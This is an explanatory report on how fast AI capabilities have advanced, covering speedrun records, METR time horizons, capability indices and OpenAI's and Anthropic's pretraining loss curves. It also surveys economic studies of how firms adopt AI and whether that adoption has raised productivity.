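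The steps have been getting smaller. About twenty records brought the time down to three minutes, and the next 57 roughly halved it, cutting an average of 1.3% each. These smaller steps came in bursts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds within three months.

METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by how original its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. For example, one contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released software library. If the factors multiply, deeper ideas supplied the remaining 1.5-fold, and the shallower ones account for 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. That is almost exactly the share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to their two big changes.

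The two results are compatible because the contest starts with a transformer, and so measures refinements made after the radical step, and because it keeps the computing scale small. A contestant has no reason to submit an invention that would help only at a thousand times the scale, and, as the contest's founder has said, some winning tricks work *only* at small scale. Gundlach, however, finds no clear case of strong scale dependence among the records, and only slightly larger gains for smaller models. Counted from GPT-2's release in 2019, the contest's progress comes to about 1.6-fold a year. Gundlach's experiments with colleagues imply almost the same rate, 1.58-fold, for models trained with about 10^18 operations.

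The contest also makes discovery look faster than it was. Most of the early records applied ideas from published research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the contest. The contest's history also omits all failed attempts. Still, a few inventions have spread beyond the contest, including Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that Chinese developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

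### An AI agent as the researcher

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an AI agent work on an unusual image-recognition network for about ten weeks. The agent proposed one change at a time, tested it, and kept it only if accuracy improved. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs rose from 69.67% to 96.59% over 67 proposals. The first accepted change accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points gained, about four fifths.

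In the apparent breakthrough that came before the refinements, the agent only added a feedforward layer to each block of the network. Transformers normally have these layers, but the weak starting design lacked them. The network also more than tripled in size during the work, so better design doesn't explain the whole improvement.

The first change's share of the progress also depends on the measure. It cut the error rate from 30.3% to 8.9%, and all the later changes cut it to 3.4%. The first change therefore accounts for 80% of the progress in percentage points, but only 56% in the logarithm of the error rate. When the agent later tried removing the feedforward layers from a much better network, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, apparently because other components now served some of the same function. A component's measured contribution thus depends heavily on when someone adds or removes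 it.

The agent's long stall is more informative. It made most of its gains in the first 13 proposals, and only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points. It kept making small variations on its best design. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule of keeping only changes that helped immediately, the same rule that leaves the retailer in the earlier example stuck at a payoff of 7.5. Progress resumed after they gave the agent access to published papers and let it rewrite more of the code, although its gains remained small. Since they made these changes together and studied a single run, nobody can tell which mattered.

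Some of the agent's findings also reversed when it moved to a larger network and a harder set of photographs. Training on blended pairs of images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on the small task but raised it by 0.77 points on the larger one.

### Improving AI on fixed computation

If AI systems take over AI research, they may improve methods much faster than anyone can build chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use two simple formulas to show why scale dependence matters in that case. Let A be the quality of the methods and T the computation available for training. The usual assumption is that

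capability = A × T

An extreme form of scale dependence would instead give

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100 under either formula. Now suppose that AI researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10. Capability rises to 10,000 under the usual formula but remains at 100 under the other, until someone provides more computation. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but forecasts that use only the first formula will exaggerate what automated research can do without new chips.

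Small experiments could also mislead the automated researchers. A design that improves faster with scale may perform worse than the established one until training runs become large. An agent that tests ideas in small runs and keeps only immediate improvements would discard such a design.

So far, agents working on the speedrun have mostly found small improvements. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The better one cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent quickly found cheap improvements but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these results are a poor guide to what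 agents can do now.

A new design could still bring a large gain at a fixed level of computation if that level were already high. The transformer's gain came gradually because researchers found the design before they built the giant training runs. If everyone had kept using LSTMs until 2023, switching to transformers then would have brought a 352-fold gain almost at once. That is about eight years of progress at the average pace of 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. AI companies already have enormous computing resources, so a new design whose advantage grew as steeply with computation could bring a much more abrupt jump than the transformer did. The jump would be smaller if the new design worked badly at first with chips and software that engineers had adapted to transformers.

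Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past scale dependence may not persist, because researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs only because they expected computation to keep growing. If the supply of computation were fixed, people or AI systems would have a strong incentive to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the history of the transformer how many such methods exist, because few people with large budgets have had a reason to search for them.

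## Trends in AI capability since 2022

Companies that train the largest AI models rarely publish their methods, so outsiders have to judge progress from test scores, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and, since November 2026, figures from two companies on how well their models predict text. These records cover less than five years, which makes it hard to tell a lasting trend from a temporary one.

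On a graph of some measure of ability against date, steady progress is a straight line. After a jump, the line continues at the same slope but from a higher level. If progress speeds up, the line becomes steeper from that point without jumping. A jump and a speed-up can also happen together.

A one-time jump in AI capability and a lasting increase in the rate of progress have different effects on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year and will be transformative after another 60, which would take six years at a steady pace. A jump of 10 points would save one year, and it would save the same amount if the goal were 200 points, or 20 years, away. Doubling the rate would save three years if the goal were 60 points away and ten years if it were 200.

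### An index built from many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. These were the best scores at several dates:

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110 |
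| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |

Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of this record as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in task length, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

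The size of the acceleration depends heavily on a few early scores. The best score rose by 7.9 points a year from January 2022 to April 2024, and by 16.6 points a year from then to November 2025, 2.1 times as fast. But if the first period starts six weeks later, when GPT-3.5 scored 119, the earlier pace drops to 4.2 points a year and the later pace is four times as fast. Epoch's fitted trend is less sensitive to a single starting point, though the early scores are very uncertain, with a range of 94 to 127 for the January 2022 model.

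Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration on four measures: the index, METR's task lengths, a combination of mathematics tests, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data and checks how well each predicts the following six months. Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

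For any single measure, however, several continuously steepening curves predicted about as well as a single bend, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The data are therefore stronger evidence against steady progress on these measures than for a single bend.

### The length of tasks

METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*. Its researchers record or estimate how long skilled people need for about 230 tasks, then have each AI model attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitted curve is

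chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds four times out of five only on tasks of up to about 1.2 hours.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That month Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her prediction much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

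By then the tests were barely hard enough to measure the models. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of the tasks were very long and none took more than 30 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to just over seven hours.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. METR researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. The models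 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Uncertainty about how long people take on METR's tasks affects the time horizons much more than their growth rate. If people need twice as long for every task as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

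The shape of the trend is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models' underlying ability rose steadily, their time horizons would seem to grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable curves fit the data equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

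The index and the time horizons also aren't fully independent evidence. People write harder tests when models master the old ones, so progress in AI influences the tests that measure it. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the two accelerations of 2024 might share a flaw in measurement, in which case they wouldn't confirm each other.

### Were reasoning models a radical change?

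Developers produce reasoning models by adding much more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Earlier training mostly taught models to imitate text. Arthur's test is whether a technology works through a new base principle, and the result here depends on whether one considers the network or how it is trained. The network is still a transformer, but trial and error is a different source of skill from imitation.

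According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The 22-point gain took eleven months. At the rate before April 2024, 7.9 points a year, it would have taken nearly three years.

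The gain came in several steps, though. The largest single advance in the best score between April 2024 and the end of 2025 came in December 2024, when o1 beat the previous record by 5.9 points. That was nine months of progress at the earlier rate, and it came three months after the previous record, so o1 was about half a year ahead of trend. AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of trend. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a leap in 2025. By August, progress on METR's measure was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

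The whole acceleration is also hard to credit to one idea. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and gave them more computation per answer. The timing doesn't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models either. The index sped up in April 2024, but o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch's list, appeared in September. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't a reasoning model, had already raised the record by four points in May.

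WeirdML was the only one of the four measures to show no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The three that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where training by trial and error is easiest because a computer can check the answers automatically. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration.

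*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the faster pace may be temporary. Reinforcement learning at first used little computation compared with earlier training, so companies could expand it quickly until it caught up. A company that devotes 1% of its training computation to reinforcement learning can increase that share a hundredfold at most. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the temporary speedup moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

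### One acceleration per company

The faster pace has nevertheless lasted about two years, and one reason may be that different companies sped up at different times. A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the Epoch index by company and attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. OpenAI had the best models after its acceleration, and Anthropic caught up after its own.

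If two companies each double their rate of improvement, overall progress doesn't become four times as fast. Suppose the leading company's score rises by 6 points a year and then by 12, while a rival's rises by 7 and then by 14, with the rival accelerating a year and a half after the leader. The best available score rises by 6 points a year, then by 12, and then by 14 once the rival takes the lead. At no point does it rise by 24 points a year, which would be four times the original rate.

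The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from early November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may be the same as at OpenAI, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. Nobody credits the 2024 acceleration to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of that time weren't good enough.

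That is a fair challenge, but two bends of similar size can have different causes. Anthropic also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend bent. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic had reasoning models for most of a year before it used enough reinforcement learning to change its pace of progress.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress to see how much the conclusion depended on the trend line. dprkay found that the same points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, combined with a 63% increase in speed instead of 100%. Starting the faster line ten weeks later made the increase 69%. dprkay thinks that AI now doubles the pace of progress, but that the speedup was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026.

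Hiring could also explain part of the speed-up. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one ranked it above every other cause. If the number of researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, as dprkay guesses, progress could speed up without better methods or help from AI.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Test scores reflect every stage of training. *Pretraining loss* isolates the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities over a body of text. A loss of 0.99 means that the model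 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of 37%, compared with 47% at a loss of 0.76.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki (2026) regards the ability to predict text as the main source of a model's intelligence, and thinks most other methods only put that intelligence to use. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

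METR fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss figures, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), says the ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

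Loss fell slowly on average before the break, but the decline was uneven. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the trend line falls in the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

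Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer pieces mean fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per piece can rise even if the model is just as good. That might have hidden some progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the pieces again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

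### Explanations for the fall in loss

The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Agents can write code and run experiments, so researchers can test more ideas. This fits the timing of the change but not its size. If AI doubled the pace of research at OpenAI, as METR's study suggests it might have done at Anthropic, and loss fell in proportion, the fall would be about 0.044 a year instead of 0.156, so something else would have to account for most of the change.

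gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. For about two years, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its scaling problem, applied two years of accumulated human research, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run, which usually takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others must improve on.

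Growth in computation alone might account for the total fall. In the experiments on small transformers, avoidable loss fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.09. If that also held for OpenAI's models, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 160 times as much computation if 0.5 of the loss were unavoidable, and about 1,600 times as much if 0.6 were. Training computation that grows 4.5-fold a year grows about 190-fold in three and a half years, roughly the time from GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026. If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, that growth would be enough to explain the total fall, but not why it came so late and so suddenly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the loss is unavoidable or how much computation was used, and Raschka would like to see the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis.

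On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

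This supports gw's account of why OpenAI's bend is so sharp, since a company without a long delay should have a smaller backlog to release. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster, OpenAI's failed attempts can't be the only cause. Both companies may have benefited from AI assistance, larger computing budgets, or a new method that spread between them.

### Why loss and test scores disagree

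Test scores did not surge in 2026, as they should have if pretraining had become seven times as fast and were the main source of ability. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index changes slope when OpenAI's loss does. The index did change slope in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a hypothesis for why test scores can rise while loss hardly changes. As Techkoll summarises it, models also differ in how well they use a long output, and improving that skill can raise scores. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but both indices let a model write as much as is useful. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how they balance prediction with the use of long outputs. METR reviews this type of note less thoroughly than its reports.

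A company's overall rate of progress can stay constant while the sources of that progress change. In 2024 and 2025, a hypothetical company's models gain 2 points a year from better prediction and 12 from better use of long outputs. In 2026, they gain 10 from prediction and 4 from long outputs. The total stays at 14 points a year, while the contribution from prediction rises fivefold. The two changes may offset each other because the company has a limited number of researchers and chips. If it moves them from reinforcement learning to pretraining, gains from long outputs slow as gains from prediction speed up.

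Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses using loss to decide when companies should slow down. Loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, measured partly by the Epoch index, but hardly changed loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are an example. A forecaster would have needed the index to notice the acceleration of 2024 and loss to notice the change in pretraining two years later.

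### Inferring a cause from a bend

A sudden jump in AI performance can come from many incremental improvements. Suppose a company finds one improvement a month, each worth 3%, but a technical fault prevents it from using any of them for two years. When engineers fix the fault, the next model is twice as good, and a graph of performance looks the same as if a single discovery had doubled it. A radical innovation, meanwhile, may cause no visible jump. For example, the transformer's advantage grew gradually with the size of training runs.

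The explanations for OpenAI's bend do differ in what they predict and in the evidence that could confirm them:

| Cause | What loss should do next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A backlog of small improvements | Fall more slowly once the backlog runs out | Internal records that date most of the improvements before 2026 |
| One new training method | Keep falling fast only if the method's advantage grows with computation | Retraining without the method loses most of the gain |
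| AI speeding up research | Keep falling fast, or faster as the AI improves | More successful experiments per researcher and per chip |
| An error of measurement | Show no bend on other text | The same 13 models tested on a larger, independent sample |

From the release of GPT-3.5 to that of the model with a loss of 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by very roughly 0.06 a year on average. If the backlog explanation is right and the pace returns to that average, loss will fall to about 0.70 after another year. If the pace since February continues, it will fall to about 0.60. Another year of releases could therefore show whether the faster pace is a temporary catch-up or a lasting acceleration, but not whether a lasting acceleration comes from a new method or from help by AI.

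The companies could answer more of the question now, since they know when they made each improvement and can retrain models without it, but little of that evidence is public. As dprkay points out, even the explanation favoured by one of Anthropic's researchers appears in METR's study of the company only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

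## Studies of firms and economies adopting AI

AI systems have improved faster since 2024, but most firms that use them report little benefit so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

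One explanation, claim (b), is that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, which takes years. But firms may also gain little because they barely use AI, or because it isn't yet good enough at the work they need. The next model could bring gains quickly if quality is the obstacle, but better models alone won't help much if firms first have to reorganise.

### How much firms use AI

The 69% figure includes a lot of light use. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Far fewer small American firms pay for AI. The JPMorganChase Institute found that AI adoption among small businesses rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). Chase (2026), which counts only spending on business cards, put the share in the mid-teens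 in July 2026. Most of the businesses that paid spent $50 or less that month.

Using AI for only a small share of working hours limits how much it can raise productivity. Narayanan points out that 40% of American adults may have been using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875%, the range Narayanan gives.

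The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That would raise an economy's annual growth from 2% to about 2.5%, far short of the several-fold acceleration that an economic definition of transformative AI requires. The forecasts have no bearing on when AI will meet a definition based on capabilities.

Statistics for Europe look a little better. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity, especially when firms use AI for image recognition and process automation. The method removes lasting differences between the groups it compares, but industries that are already becoming more productive may also adopt AI sooner.

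### The J-curve in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the productivity J-curve within individual manufacturers. Their main source is a 2021 US Census Bureau survey, which 68% of the selected plants answered. The average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. Managers reported whether their plants used AI for tasks such as quality control and maintenance, or used technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. A second source follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

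McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. They then estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in the index changes total factor productivity:

| Comparison | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants that used more AI because they had the expertise | about −44% |

The first comparison probably understates the loss, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI and would have been more productive anyway. To remove this bias, the third comparison uses a survey question about obstacles to AI, which some managers answered by naming a lack of AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues assume that this difference between managers affects productivity only through the use of AI.

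The 44% loss applies to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. They were less digitised than average, so their AI may have had poor data to learn from. The estimate is also fragile, because plants that reported no lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI than the others. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, a 5% productivity gap between them and the others is enough to imply a 44% loss for a full standard deviation. The method would magnify any other cause of that gap in the same way, such as overconfident managers who also run their plants badly. However, McElheran and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant gap in two sets of plants where having the expertise didn't go with more AI use, which makes a hidden cause less likely.

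Plants at least 25 years old accounted for much of the loss. When they adopted AI, they dropped management routines that had worked. For instance, frontline staff reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to these changes, comparing a 32% loss from the changes with a total loss of 68%. The share is only about a third if the losses are measured in logarithms. AI also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. The dip therefore reflects real disruption as well as investment that the accounts miss.

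These data don't show how long the dip lasts, because they don't record when each firm adopted AI and the performance figures end in 2022. Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 and survived did grow faster until 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity at younger plants. Greater AI use was also associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%.

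The firms that gained later may not be the ones that lost at first. Older firms lost more and then benefited less, while the youngest seem to have gained from the start. If half of all plants were old and lost 6% at once without ever recovering, and the other half were young and gained 1% a year, average productivity would be down 2.5% after one year, back to normal after six and up 2% after ten. The average would follow a J-curve although no single plant did. In that case, the economic benefits of AI would depend on young firms growing and replacing old ones, which could take longer than waiting for old firms to adapt.

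### Evidence from newer AI

The factory study ends before the release of ChatGPT. The AI it covers mostly made predictions within a production process, whereas an employee can start using a language model through a web browser. The JPMorganChase Institute's study covers the period after ChatGPT's release, using transactions by about 124,000 small businesses. Businesses that began paying for AI every month took in about $47,000, or about 4%, more in their first year than businesses that only tried it.

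Results differed by the age of the business here too. Between months 13 and 18, businesses up to three years old were 6.1% ahead of the comparison group, and those aged four to seven were 7.3% ahead. Those aged eight or more showed no significant gain at any point in 18 months. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have processes that make AI harder to fit in, but that the data can't be used to test this. Businesses may keep paying for AI because they are already growing, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

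Profit rose by much less than revenue. Expenses rose by about $31,000, leaving about $16,000 in added profit, or 1.3% of the average business's annual revenue of $1.2 million. The Institute describes profit margins as largely unchanged.

Gains were much larger on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adoption raised small sellers' monthly sales by 51.6%, with the largest proportional gains for the smallest firms. Sellers may adopt new tools just when they plan to expand, which would inflate the estimate, but a second method meant to correct for such biases gave a similar result. In product categories where buyers and sellers had lacked information, total sales grew and new sellers entered, so the gains there did not come only from taking other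 sellers' customers. Sellers could gain without much reorganisation because the platform had already organised the data, software and contact with customers.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that software output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more often led to revisions. If a feature takes 60 hours to write and 40 to review, an agent that cuts the writing to 20 hours should reduce the total from 100 hours to 60, provided review time stays the same. If review now takes 60 hours, the total is 80 and half the saving is lost. Slower review could also delay the capability date, since AI companies have to check the code their agents write.

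*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier employment trend. Relative to non-adopters, employment at these firms was 6% lower after two years and 11% lower by late 2025. The entire gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. National employment hardly changed. The growing gap suggests that firms adjust slowly, but it doesn't show that they became more productive, because a firm that hires less may also produce less.

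The need for system-wide change therefore seems to delay some of AI's economic effect, most clearly in old firms and wherever people must check or pass on the AI's work. But it can't explain all of the delay, because most firms still use AI too little to gain much even from tasks that need no reorganisation.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to AI to take decades but still be large. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth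 century, even though the problems this causes are obvious.

In their account, safety concerns also slow adoption. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

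*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace and that cautious institutions matter less. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just ask ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The group also argues that only a few adopters matter at first: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models and face few rules about doing so. If AI automates their research, they can reach extreme capabilities while most hospitals and factories still work as they do now.

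Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. They say that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the first came out. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% is far from the figure for doctors given earlier partly because the two measure different things, and both are too old to show how doctors use AI now.

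Much of this dispute comes from mixing two definitions of transformative AI. The argument about AI companies concerns when AI will meet the capability definition, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss when it will meet the economic one. The two sides still disagree about whether extremely capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use, for instance by helping officials reduce bureaucracy.

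The American factory survey gives some support to each side. Among managers, 43% said cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 28% cited difficulty finding a use for it, and only about 1% cited uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. Cheaper and more capable AI could reduce the two main obstacles without any institutional reform. But McElheran and colleagues found large losses at plants that had already overcome these obstacles, and factories face fewer safety rules about AI than hospitals do.

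Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In 2025 they said their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of social transformation, but they now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

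### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Factories that wanted electric power had to wait for generating stations, cheap motors and new buildings, whereas a firm can rent a language model over the internet. In the factory survey, AI use was associated with spending on cloud computing but not with computer equipment on the premises. McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that firms that had already digitised had a much easier time. Earlier investment in computers may therefore have completed part of the reorganisation that AI requires, except at firms whose records are still on paper.

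Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to AI removes one step in its diffusion, but think this speeds diffusion up only slightly. In the 1990s, computers were expensive, so people had years to get used to the internet before they bought one. With AI, people have to decide immediately whether to use each new ability, so adoption feels faster than it is.

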